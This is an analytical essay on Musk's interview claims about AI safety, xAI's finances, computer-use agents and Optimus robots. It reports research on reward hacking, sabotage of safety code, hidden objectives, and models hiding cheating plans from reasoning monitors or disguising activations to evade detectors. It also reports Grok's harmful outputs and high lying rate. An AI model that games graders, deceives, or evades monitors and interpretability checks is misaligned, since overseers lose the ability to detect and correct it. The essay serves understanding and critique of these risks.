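A model that learns to cheat its graders can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly elsewhere, and when asked to help with safety research, it sabotaged the code 12% of the time. If the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour went away. As in the insecure code experiment, the effect depended on whether the model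 was acting against what people wanted.

OpenAI's customers never used the o3 versions in this study, and nobody has published the same test on Grok. But the mechanism is general, because a model that learns to produce what the grader rewards will score well in every training environment. Patel remarked that xAI had scaled up reinforcement learning more than anyone else, and Musk agreed, "for now". If the o3 result carries over, more of that training would make a model more capable but less likely to be truthful when nobody can check its answers.

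The result also points to a weakness in a proposal that Musk made to The Economist in July, according to SmokingJoe's summary. He wanted rival companies to examine each other's most advanced models for a week or two before release. This is more credible than a company testing its own models, because competitors have a motive to find faults. But a model that follows graders may behave well only while it thinks it is being examined, so the examiners would need methods like the one in this experiment, and access to the model's internals.

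### The debugger

Musk himself proposed this kind of access when Patel asked how xAI would deal with reward hacking. He wants a "debugger" for the AI's mind. Programmers use a debugger to run software one step at a time until they find the faulty line. Musk wants to trace an AI's mistake, or its attempt to deceive, to single neurons if necessary, and to find out which stage of training caused it. He praised Anthropic's work on this and said the problem was harder than debugging normal code but solvable.

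Researchers in the field of interpretability look for patterns of activity in a neural network that correspond to ideas, such as a city or a security hole, and trace how one pattern triggers another as the network produces an answer. They can't look for a faulty line of code, because the network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

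Under favourable conditions, such tools can find a hidden motive. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the known biases of its grader and to conceal this. They then asked four teams, who all knew there was something to find, to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed.

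Google DeepMind's interpretability team has tried to answer Musk's other question, about which stage of training is responsible. The team found that most safety-related properties of Google's Gemini models seem to come from pre-training on large amounts of text and fine-tuning on example answers. Reinforcement learning mattered less, which surprised the team, and they warned against assuming that this holds for other models. In o3, by contrast, the tendency to follow graders grew during reinforcement learning. The two teams studied different properties in different models, so both may be right, and a company would have to repeat the tracing for each model.

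Tools like these are useful only while the model's internal workings remain reliable evidence of what it is doing. Suppose a company penalises a model whenever the debugger detects a deceptive thought. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer deceiving, or by deceiving in a way the debugger misses. Training rewards both equally, so if the second is easier to learn, the company ends up with a deceptive model that the debugger doesn't flag. Mowshowitz calls training on such signals "The Most Forbidden Technique".

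Researchers have seen this happen with the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down its plan.

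That experiment concerned text, whereas Musk wants to read neurons. A model's internal activity is probably harder to disguise than its words, because the model needs that activity to work out the answer. But in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Luke Bailey and colleagues crafted inputs that made a model produce harmful answers while its internal activity looked harmless to the detectors they tested. Training with a penalty would automatically search for the kind of disguises they looked for on purpose.

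The interview doesn't support Mowshowitz's suspicion that Musk wants to train against the debugger in this way. In both Patel's transcript and Cheeky Pint's, Musk talks about finding where a mistake came from, and never about penalising the model for what the debugger shows. If a debugger traces a lie to bad training data or a grader that rewards cheating, xAI can remove the data or repair the grader without teaching the model to hide from the debugger.

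The suspicion has some basis, though, because Musk didn't say what xAI would do once it had found the fault. Even careful repairs carry a mild form of the same risk. If engineers keep retraining a model until the debugger finds no fault, they are selecting for models that pass the check. To guard against this, xAI could reserve some of its interpretability methods for a final test after development.

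### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

By late 2026, leaders of rival AI companies were arguing in public about whether people should ever let superintelligent AI decide for them. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. On this view, if an AI can prevent disasters better than any person can, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show that they are safer.

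Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed to Amodei's public support for human control and said the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

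Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei, too, called letting AI govern "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI finish a particular job, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, about which he had mixed views. He was willing to limit how independently AI builds the next generation of AI, and to slow some uses so that people can adjust to losing jobs. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without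 changing what they build, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed about the slogans. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report.

The executives hardly disagree in public about who should govern. They differ on how much they would let AI do alone, and Amodei's distinction is harder to apply than it sounds. A government might let AI assess tax returns, then benefit claims, then parole applications. Each is a particular job, but together they are a large part of governing. Courts and voters could still overrule the AI if they understood its decisions well enough to know when they should.

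Unlike the others, who state a preference, Musk makes a forecast. Mills notes that Musk had recently repeated his old line that people will be "like pet Labradors" to superintelligence, although he has also backed brain implants to help them keep up. The executives who say that humans must stay in charge haven't explained how they would control a system far more intelligent than they are, and the o3 experiments suggest that present training methods won't solve that problem.

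The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science, because the systems that run them will be too complicated. People could then lose control, much as Musk predicts, without anyone deciding to give it up.

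## How xAI's products, revenue and safety work compare with the plan

xAI is Musk's own attempt to build the AI that he expects people to lose control of. He told Patel he would be surprised if nobody had achieved digital human emulation by the end of 2026, and that it would open up "trillions of dollars of revenue". With less than four weeks left, the best agents still fail at much of what people do at a computer, and Musk admits that his models trail Anthropic's. xAI's quarterly revenue has grown more than ninefold in a year anyway, and about half of it seems to come from renting chips to Anthropic. Its safety record is poor, and in February Musk defended running it without a safety department.

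### From customer service to trillions

Musk argued that until robots are common, AI can only do digital work or make people more productive, so its most useful role is to do what a person can do at a computer. xAI's project to build this is called Macrohard, a play on Microsoft's name.

The first market would be customer service. Many companies' systems have no API, the interface through which programs normally exchange data, and connecting to old software is slow. An AI that could read a screen and use a mouse could log in to the applications that outsourced staff already use and start work immediately. It would then move up to harder jobs. In Cheeky Pint's transcript, Musk imagines it running 1,000 or 10,000 copies of a chip design program at once, and later doing mechanical design.

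Musk put customer service at about 1% of the world economy, or close to a trillion dollars, which looks high. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2024, with median pay of about $43,000. Their wages came to some $120 billion, or 0.4% of American output, though managers, offices and software add to the cost. Musk also planned to charge "a fraction of the cost", so xAI would earn a fraction of what companies spend now.

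He said this business had no barriers to entry, meaning that xAI could start without rebuilding anyone's software. But any other company with a capable agent could do the same, and competition would push prices down towards the cost of computing.

The larger figure has the same weakness. Musk pointed out that Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Google mostly produce digital output, so a human emulator could create one of the world's most valuable companies "overnight". But as he said, Nvidia's designs are valuable because nobody else can make any that good. If every firm could hire ten thousand emulated chip designers, designs would become cheap, and chip buyers would get much of the gain.

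Patel kept asking why xAI would win. Musk agreed that everyone would try to build the same thing and jokingly declined to give away secrets. He said he knew the way because it was "pretty much the Tesla path", and he expected xAI to be able to switch on more chips than its rivals. Mowshowitz observed that none of this explained why xAI would get there first, or why anyone would still care about revenue in a world with digital humans.

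### Driving a computer

Most AI agents operate a computer in turns. A program takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, which chooses one action, such as a click at a particular point. The program carries out the action, takes another screenshot, and the cycle repeats. This works for filling in a form, but each turn can take seconds.

Musk described xAI's version as a "self-driving computer". Tesla's driving software turns video from the car's cameras directly into steering and braking. Tesla trained it largely on recordings of human drivers, which pair the camera footage with the driver's actions. The equivalent for office work would be video of people's screens, matched with every keystroke and mouse movement. Collison asked whether the plan was to train on vast quantities of human behaviour, and Musk would not say.

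If it was, xAI started with far less data than Tesla had. Tesla's customers had bought millions of cars that could record driving, but xAI has no comparable fleet of office computers. It can record its own employees and those of Musk's other companies, or pay contractors to let it record their work.

Imitation is also known to be a poor way to teach an AI to recover from its mistakes, because skilled people rarely make those mistakes in the recordings it learns from. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and can't recover from the rest will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Practice can teach an agent to recover, and it is easier on a computer than on a road, because engineers can reset a computer after every failure and let the agent try again millions of times.

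Memory is a harder problem, because an employee may need to remember what a customer agreed to last spring, while a driver seldom needs to know what happened an hour ago. The comparison also assumes that Tesla's approach to self-driving worked. Mowshowitz calls the result decent but doubts that Tesla has solved the problem.

### Macrohard at the deadline

xAI was using early versions of its emulators as colleagues before the interview. In eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Testing ‘Employees’ That Aren’t Human*, the former xAI engineer Sulaiman Ghori recalls people asking him why someone who reported to him wasn't in that day, when the "someone" was an AI. He said that one engineer led a project with about 20 agents.

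In February, Musk made Macrohard one of xAI's four divisions, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). A month later he announced that Tesla and xAI would build it together. He suggested it could in principle simulate the functions of entire companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI and Tesla Launch “Macrohard,” a Playful Dig at Microsoft*.

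In a post quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Tesla And xAI Are Building ‘Digital Optimus’*, Musk described a two-part design in which Grok, the "master conductor/navigator", directs a second, faster system. The faster system works from the past five seconds of screen video and keyboard and mouse actions.

SpaceX scheduled a three-day livestream for September in which three employees would build a company with an agent called Grok Bot as their only worker, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX AI team to build a company live using Grok* (The News International, 2026). *SpaceX AI team to livestream how it uses Grok to build businesses* (Sunil, 2026) listed product development, marketing and customer support among the agent's tasks. That is close to the business Musk described, but an agent's developers can get more out of it than an ordinary customer could.

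The second demonstration was more technically impressive. On 1 December, an agent called Groktimus played the action game Diablo IV with human players for three hours, according to Imperatrice (2026) in *L'IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer*. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said it uses the same technology as Tesla's cars and robots, taking in streaming video and producing mouse and keyboard actions. It doesn't read the game's memory or use an API, according to henry (2026) in *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！*. An agent that worked in turns, studying a screenshot before each action, would probably have been too slow to survive in the game.

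Some unconvinced viewers pointed out that the broadcast's display of keys and mouse movements proved only that something, possibly a script or a person, was sending commands to the game. Korean viewers thought a human had briefly taken over at one point. 함 (2026), in *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속*, noted that foreign media wanted the technology verified.

Even if Groktimus played every second unaided, Diablo tests only some of the skills an office job requires. Players need fast reactions and can see within moments whether an action worked. Someone who handles refunds has plenty of time, but has to interpret a policy, notice when two records disagree, and know when to ask a manager.

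Benchmarks for office-style tasks give a more favourable picture of the industry. OSWorld, which Tianbao Xie and colleagues published in 2024, contains 369 tasks in ordinary desktop and web programs. People completed about 72% of them, and the best AI at the time completed 12%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a revised version. On short tasks with clear instructions, then, AI had matched people well before Musk's deadline.

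OpenAI's agents often fail to finish longer research tasks without help, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the rate for everything a researcher does at a computer is probably lower.

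Musk predicted that AI would be able to do everything a person can do at a computer. He is going to miss his deadline, because OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the half-day research tasks their own developers give them. Those tasks are much harder than most customer service, however, and the agents' success rate doubled in seven months. Musk would have a good case if he had predicted only that AI would be able to do the routine parts of customer service by December.

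### Rent from competitors

In the interview, Patel put OpenAI's annual revenue at $20 billion, Anthropic's at $10 billion and xAI's at a reported $1 billion. Musk replied that these sums would look small compared with revenue from the digital human.

xAI's results now appear in SpaceX's accounts, in a segment that also includes X's advertising and subscriptions and, since August, the coding company Cursor. The investor Tomasz Tunguz extracted the 2025 figures from SpaceX's prospectus. SiliconANGLE (2026) and ICTbusiness reported the second quarter of 2026, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) the third.

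| SpaceX's AI segment | 2025, full year | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.2 billion | $2.6 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Operating result | −$6.4 billion | −$1.3 billion | About +$1 billion (estimate) |
| Capital spending | $12.7 billion | $15.8 billion | $16.4 billion |

The estimate comes from subtraction. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) gives an operating profit of $2.79 billion for the whole company and $2.37 billion for the segment that includes Starlink, which leaves $0.42 billion for rockets and AI together. Rockets lost $0.54 billion in the previous quarter. If they lost the same again, AI made an operating profit of just under $1 billion. This would be a sharp turn, because the AI business's operating loss had quadrupled from $1.6 billion in 2024, according to Benzinga.

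Most of the improvement seems to have come from renting out data centres. The programmer Simon Willison quoted a passage from SpaceX's prospectus stating that Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use computers at Colossus and Colossus 2. The full rate comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to half of the segment's revenue. In the second quarter, when Anthropic was still paying a reduced fee, one unnamed customer provided 19.5% of all SpaceX's revenue. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* took this customer to be Anthropic. Google and the startup Reflection AI also rent capacity.

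Excluding advertising and Anthropic's rent, third-quarter revenue comes to about $3.3 billion. That includes rent from the other tenants, revenue from Cursor, and everything that people and companies pay for Grok and X, so Grok's own sales must be well below it. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Anthropic now owes SpaceX $15 billion a year, more than the figure Patel gave in February for Anthropic's entire annual revenue.

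SpaceX can also count on only about three months of rent at any time, because either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Meanwhile, it spends more than $16 billion a quarter on equipment that takes years to pay off.

Musk has shown that he can switch on chips quickly. SpaceX's computing capacity rose from 0.4 to 1.4 GW in the year to June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. That did not put xAI ahead of OpenAI, which had about 1.9 GW in 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. xAI expected to win by running more chips than its rivals, but it has leased a large share of its chips to one of them. A few days before the Diablo broadcast, according to henry, Musk complained that if his AI couldn't compete, the company might as well rent out its chips.

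SpaceX is still speeding up its expansion. On its October earnings call, it forecast capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion for the last quarter of 2026 and was confident of adding 10 GW of computing in 2027, according to 智通财经's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Nearly all of that computing must be on the ground, because 10 GW would take about 83,000 AI1 satellites, far more than SpaceX could launch by the end of 2027. This is hard to reconcile with Musk's statement to Patel that "you won't be able to scale on the ground".

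### Catching up with Claude

Musk has money and chips but does not yet have the best model. In March, xAI was rebuilding after a series of departures and hired two people from Cursor, which investors had valued at $29.3 billion the previous November, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX then bought Cursor for $60 billion.

Musk told Cursor's staff in August that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) takes these remarks from a report in The Information that relied on five anonymous insiders. Musk's later public statements make the report easy to believe. On 10 November he said that Grok 4.8, which was not yet out, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass it within two or three months, which means by early February 2027.

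Musk's rivals are also improving their models. In July, SpaceX and Cursor intended their first joint model to compete with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026). Four months later, Musk was comparing Grok with Opus 5.5. Even if Grok 5 meets his forecast, Anthropic may already have replaced the model it surpasses.

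Cursor may still be SpaceX's most useful purchase for Macrohard. Programmers use it all day, and its records can show which of the AI's changes they kept, which they corrected and how. This resembles the stream of data Tesla gets from its drivers, at least for one profession.

### "Everyone's job is safety"

In the week after the interview, two of xAI's twelve cofounders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced they were leaving. Mowshowitz thought this was less alarming than it sounded, because the twelve were far from equal. He also noted that employees whose shares had become SpaceX stock had less reason to stay. He was more worried that the few people who had done xAI's public safety work had also left.

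Hayden Field of The Verge spoke to two former employees, who asked not to be named. One, who had left earlier in the year, said "Safety is a dead org at xAI" and that little review remained beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. The other said engineers released changes to the public immediately, that for a long time no human reviewed them, and that Musk wanted the model to be "more unhinged" because he saw safety as censorship. Field also noted that the new organisation chart Musk posted included no safety team.

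Mowshowitz posted some of these quotations on X, and Musk replied that there was no such team "because everyone's job is safety". He dismissed safety departments as fake and powerless, and said their purpose is to calm outsiders. He said that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety department and make the safest car and the safest rocket.

Mowshowitz answered that safety should be everyone's job, and so should security and quality, but companies still employ specialists in all of them. He added that Musk had his facts wrong. Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, and SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. The comparison also leaves out outside checks. NASA examined SpaceX's Dragon capsule for years before letting astronauts fly in it, and American regulators can force Tesla to recall cars, but no agency has to certify a new version of Grok before millions of people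 use it.

The two anonymous former employees may have grievances, and they know only the parts of xAI they worked in, so they can't establish how it reviews every model or what it has done since they left. But in his reply, Musk confirmed their central claim, that xAI had no safety department, and he did not dispute their account of how it released changes. Grok's public failures are also what one would expect from a company that worked as they described.

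### Grok's failures in public

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about other things. xAI said that someone had changed the model's standing instructions without permission. It promised that employees would no longer be able to change those instructions without review, and that a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

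The "MechaHitler" posts followed less than two months later. xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had been live for 16 hours and had given Grok unwanted instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Any review and monitoring xAI had added since May had not prevented a second failure of the same kind. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Grok* also lists privacy leaks and allegations that xAI manipulated benchmark results in 2025. In the largest known leak, Forbes found that August that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations that users had shared by link.

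The most serious case began at the end of December 2025, when X users found that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The group is hardly neutral, since X once sued it, but the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission both opened investigations. X restricted the feature in mid-January, about three weeks before the interview in which Musk explained how Grok would come to care about humanity. One of Field's sources blamed Grok's move into sexual content partly on xAI having let its safety team go.

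Incidents like these show that the company's controls failed, but they are a poor way to rank companies. Grok answers in public on X, while most conversations with ChatGPT and Claude are private, so outsiders notice more of Grok's mistakes. The image estimate is stronger evidence because it comes from a random sample and implies that well over half of the pictures were sexualised, which is too many to be explained by rare slips.

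### A written policy with a low bar

xAI does have a safety policy on paper. It published a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and delivered one in August. Grok 4 had by then been out for six weeks without the usual report on its safety tests, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised in public. xAI published that report in August too.

To its credit, the August policy sets limits that anyone can check. Grok must answer fewer than one in 20 questions from a set it is supposed to refuse, such as questions about biological weapons. To measure honesty, xAI uses a test called MASK, which finds out what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. The policy lets xAI release Grok if it lies less than half the time on this test. Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases, and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, lied in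 49%.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit to which Musk gave $10 million, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. In December 2025 the panel gave xAI a D, while Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, C+. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so they may underrate unpublished safety work. Counting such work would not help xAI much on honesty, though, because xAI chose the 50% limit itself, and Musk's whole plan for safe AI depends on Grok telling the truth.

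## Optimus production and robots that build robots

Musk said physical robots would bring "unlimited capability" because they could build more of themselves. A robot workforce that made all its own parts would grow very fast, but one that had to buy even a few from ordinary suppliers would soon grow no faster than those suppliers. Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week in August 2026, but it has not delivered any to other companies, and no published evidence shows the robots building each other.

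### Three exponentials

Musk had already called Optimus the "infinite money glitch" on Tesla's October 2025 earnings call, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). In the interview, he explained the phrase by saying that a robot's usefulness is roughly the product of three things that each grow exponentially: digital intelligence, AI chip capability, and electromechanical dexterity. He said the robots would then start making robots, and called the result a "recursive multiplicative exponential".

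Multiplying exponentials only gives a steeper exponential. Suppose AI software became twice as good every year, chips every two years and dexterity every four. Usefulness would then grow each year by a factor of

$$2^{1} \times 2^{1/2} \times 2^{1/4} = 2^{1.75} \approx 3.4,$$

so it would double about every seven months. The second step changes more. If each generation of robots is more useful than the last, each new robot takes less robot time to build, and the growth rate itself rises. Musk compared this to a supernova, which is fair for the ideal case.

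Real robots would improve less than multiplying the three factors implies. The factors overlap, since much of the improvement in AI comes from better chips. Greater dexterity also stops helping at some point, because a hand that already fits a connector reliably won't fit twice as many when it becomes twice as dexterous. Multiplication can also weaken Musk's case, because a robot with excellent software is almost useless if its hand keeps breaking.

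Collison objected that robots multiply only labour, not land or copper. Musk responded by citing the Sun's energy output, which doesn't address the supply of copper. But copper would not stop the first billion robots. If each contained 5 kilograms, they would need 5 million tons, about a fifth of the world's annual mine production.

The objection is much stronger against the economy Musk went on to describe, 100,000 times the size of today's. If copper use grew in proportion, mines would have to produce over 2 trillion tons a year. That is about 400 times the US Geological Survey's estimate of all the copper in deposits on land, including undiscovered ones. An economy of that size would have to use other materials or mine beyond Earth.

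### A workforce that builds itself

A small example shows what the loop depends on. Start with 10,000 robots that do nothing but build more robots, and let $m$ be the months of robot labour that each new one takes, including the work of expanding the factories. If robots can make everything they need and never wear out, their number after $t$ months is

$$N(t) = 10{,}000 \times e^{t/m}.$$

It doubles every 0.69 × $m$ months, or about every eight months if $m$ is 12.

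Making the robot itself may not take much labour. Musk said in January 2025 that Optimus would cost less than $20,000 to make at a million a year. If half of $20,000 ultimately went on wages of $15 an hour, each robot would take about 670 hours of human work. A robot that matched a person's pace for 140 hours a week would do that work in about five weeks. Building the extra factories, refineries and mines would take far longer, so the table below uses 6 to 24 months.

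Now suppose that robots can't make some share $s$ of the parts. Outside suppliers have the capacity to make parts for 1,000 complete robots a month. If they can concentrate on the 10% that robots can't make, they can supply 10,000 robots a month. Monthly output is then the smaller of two limits:

$$\text{output} = \min\left(\frac{N}{m},\ \frac{1{,}000}{s}\right)$$

The table shows how many robots there would be after five years.

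| Robot labour per new robot | Robots make all parts | 1% from outside | 10% from outside | 50% from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 220 million | 4.1 million | 550,000 | 130,000 |
| 12 months | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 420,000 | 120,000 |
| 24 months | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 93,000 |

Halving the labour from 12 months to 6 multiplies the result by about 150 if robots make every part, but increases it by only about a third if 10% of the parts come from outside.

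Once monthly robot production reaches the suppliers' limit, it stops rising until the suppliers expand. If the suppliers grow by 20% a year, so does robot production, however fast the robots work. Cutting the outside share from 10% to 5% doubles output once but doesn't change the growth rate after that. Tesla would have to keep cutting the share to keep growing faster than its suppliers. If it halved the share every year while the suppliers grew by 20%, output would multiply by 2.4 each year.

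Earlier designs for self-copying machines also relied on parts the machines couldn't make. The RepRap, a 3D printer from 2008, could print about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Its owners still had to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the machine, so it spread only as fast as people were willing to do that. In a 1980 NASA study of a lunar factory that would copy itself, Earth would keep supplying some of the parts that were hardest to make, such as electronics.

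Chips and magnets would probably be the last Optimus parts that still had to come from outside. Musk expects chips to be the scarce input in three to four years. Robots could carry wafers around a chip factory, but cheap labour would not produce many more chips, because output depends on machines that only a few companies know how to make. In April 2025 Musk told investors that China's export controls on rare earth magnets, which go into the robot's motors, had affected Optimus.

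The robots also have to last longer than each takes to build a replacement, or the workforce shrinks. If building a robot takes 12 months of robot labour and robots last five years on average, replacing worn-out robots raises the doubling time from about eight months to ten.

### The hand and the supply chain

In October 2026 Musk said that Tesla still had to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026). A robot that costs $20,000 and works 140 hours a week comes to less than a dollar an hour if it lasts three years, but about $33 an hour if it lasts a month. That is more than the average American factory worker earns, and neither figure includes power, repairs or supervision.

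In the interview, Musk said the hand was a harder electromechanical problem than the rest of the robot combined. A human hand has more than 20 degrees of freedom (independent ways its joints can move), and a robot has to fit the motors, gears and sensors for them into about the space of a hand and forearm. Musk said he had seen no other robot with a great hand. He first said that Optimus "will have" a hand with all the degrees of freedom of a human one, then that it "does have" one.

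Later events support Musk's claim that the hand is hard to build, but not his claim to have solved it. Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026), which relays a report in The Information, describes fragile hands, misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers that couldn't maintain quality at high volume. On the October call, a Tesla engineer said that the hand was among the hardest parts of the hardware and that the custom gears still raised reliability concerns. Musk explained that the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough to survive constant wear, and that they can't heal as skin does. Tesla's rival Figure had similar trouble when it tested its robots at a BMW factory, where the forearm failed most often.

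Musk also told his hosts that Tesla couldn't pick any of Optimus's parts from a catalogue "at any price", except perhaps the capacitors. Tesla designed its own electronics, sensors and actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move each joint. On the second-quarter call, he contrasted this with Tesla's cars, for which it could buy wheels, mirrors and windshield glass from existing suppliers. He expected Optimus to be the hardest product Tesla had tried to scale up, according to AllMind's transcript. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, reported from the October call that the robot has about 10,000 parts and that the slowest to arrive limits how fast it can be built.

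This is true of Optimus but not of humanoids in general. Chinese makers already buy or build motors and gearboxes for thousands of robots a year. Tesla chose custom parts because it wants a robot 5 feet 11 inches tall that can carry heavy objects for long periods without overheating.

According to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Tesla plans to make more of its own parts for the next version, Optimus 4, including some circuit boards. That would reduce its dependence on suppliers, but it would bring Tesla closer to robots that build robots only if robots made those parts.

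### Learning without a fleet

Musk expects much of the robot's intelligence to come from Tesla's cars. Every second, a Tesla takes in 1.5 gigabytes of data, mostly video, and puts out 2 kilobytes of control commands, a reduction of 750,000 to one. The software has to ignore the leaves on a roadside tree but not the traffic lights. Musk thinks a robot has to do essentially the same, and that most of human life is also "photons in, controls out".

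Patel saw two problems with this. A driver only steers, accelerates and brakes, while a robot has dozens of joints to coordinate. Tesla also got its driving data from customers, who had a use for the cars before the self-driving software worked, but nobody will buy robots that don't work. Musk agreed that this was "an important limitation". Touch is a further difficulty, because a hand often hides the object it is holding from the camera, and driving data contains nothing about how hard to grip.

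Musk proposes an "Optimus Academy" where at least 10,000 robots, and perhaps 20,000 to 30,000, would practise different tasks. Millions of simulated robots would practise in a version of the simulator Tesla built for its cars. Simulators never get friction and soft materials exactly right, so skills learned in them often fail on a real robot. Tesla would use the physical robots to find where the simulation was wrong.

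By a rough estimate, this falls far short of replacing the cars as a source of experience. If 20,000 robots practised for 20 hours a day, they would produce 400,000 hours of experience a day. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) counts 9.7 million cars delivered since the company began, and if people drove each one for an hour a day, they would produce about 25 times as much. Tesla records only a fraction of that driving, but most of it is competent, whereas many of the robots' attempts will fail.

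The robots do have the advantage that Tesla can make them practise exactly what they get wrong, but someone then has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Musk called the method "self-play", a term from programs that mastered games such as Go by playing against themselves. The rules of Go determine who won, but no such rule determines whether a robot has seated a cable properly. A robot that learned to fool the camera checking its work would be another case of reward hacking.

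By October Tesla was planning 10,000 to 20,000 robots for the Academy, and Musk said the company was still working through problems with the AI's architecture. He promised to show, within a month or two, a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. Tesla intends to put its AI5 chip in the robot around April 2027.

### Robots built, sold and at work

Musk told Patel and Collison that Optimus 3 was the right version for making about a million robots a year, and that Tesla would want Optimus 4 before making ten million. A week before the interview was published, Tesla announced that it would replace its Model S and X production lines in Fremont, California, with a factory meant to make a million Optimus robots a year, according to MarketBeat (2026).

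Tesla's first- and second-quarter reports listed that factory and another in Texas as under construction. The third-quarter report, in October, listed Fremont as in early production and announced the first robots that met Tesla's standard for mass production. As 易 points out, it left the capacity column blank and gave no figures for output, orders or revenue.

The only production count comes from The Information. According to Lambert's summary, Tesla went from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred in August, and managers were aiming for more than 1,000 by the end of the year. A million a year is about 20,000 a week, so 1,000 would be 5% of the target. Tesla would have to double its output every 12 weeks to get from 1,000 to 20,000 within a year. Its output recently grew tenfold in about one quarter, but from a very small base.

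Musk said in October that reaching 20,000 robots a week would take at least a year. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, he said he expected Tesla to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). The Texas factory, where Tesla wants to make ten million a year, should start production around summer 2027, according to Electrek. So far this fits the interview, in which Musk expected a slow start and set no date for the million. That number is not absurd for Tesla, since Tesla (2026) reported building 464,391 vehicles in the third quarter alone.

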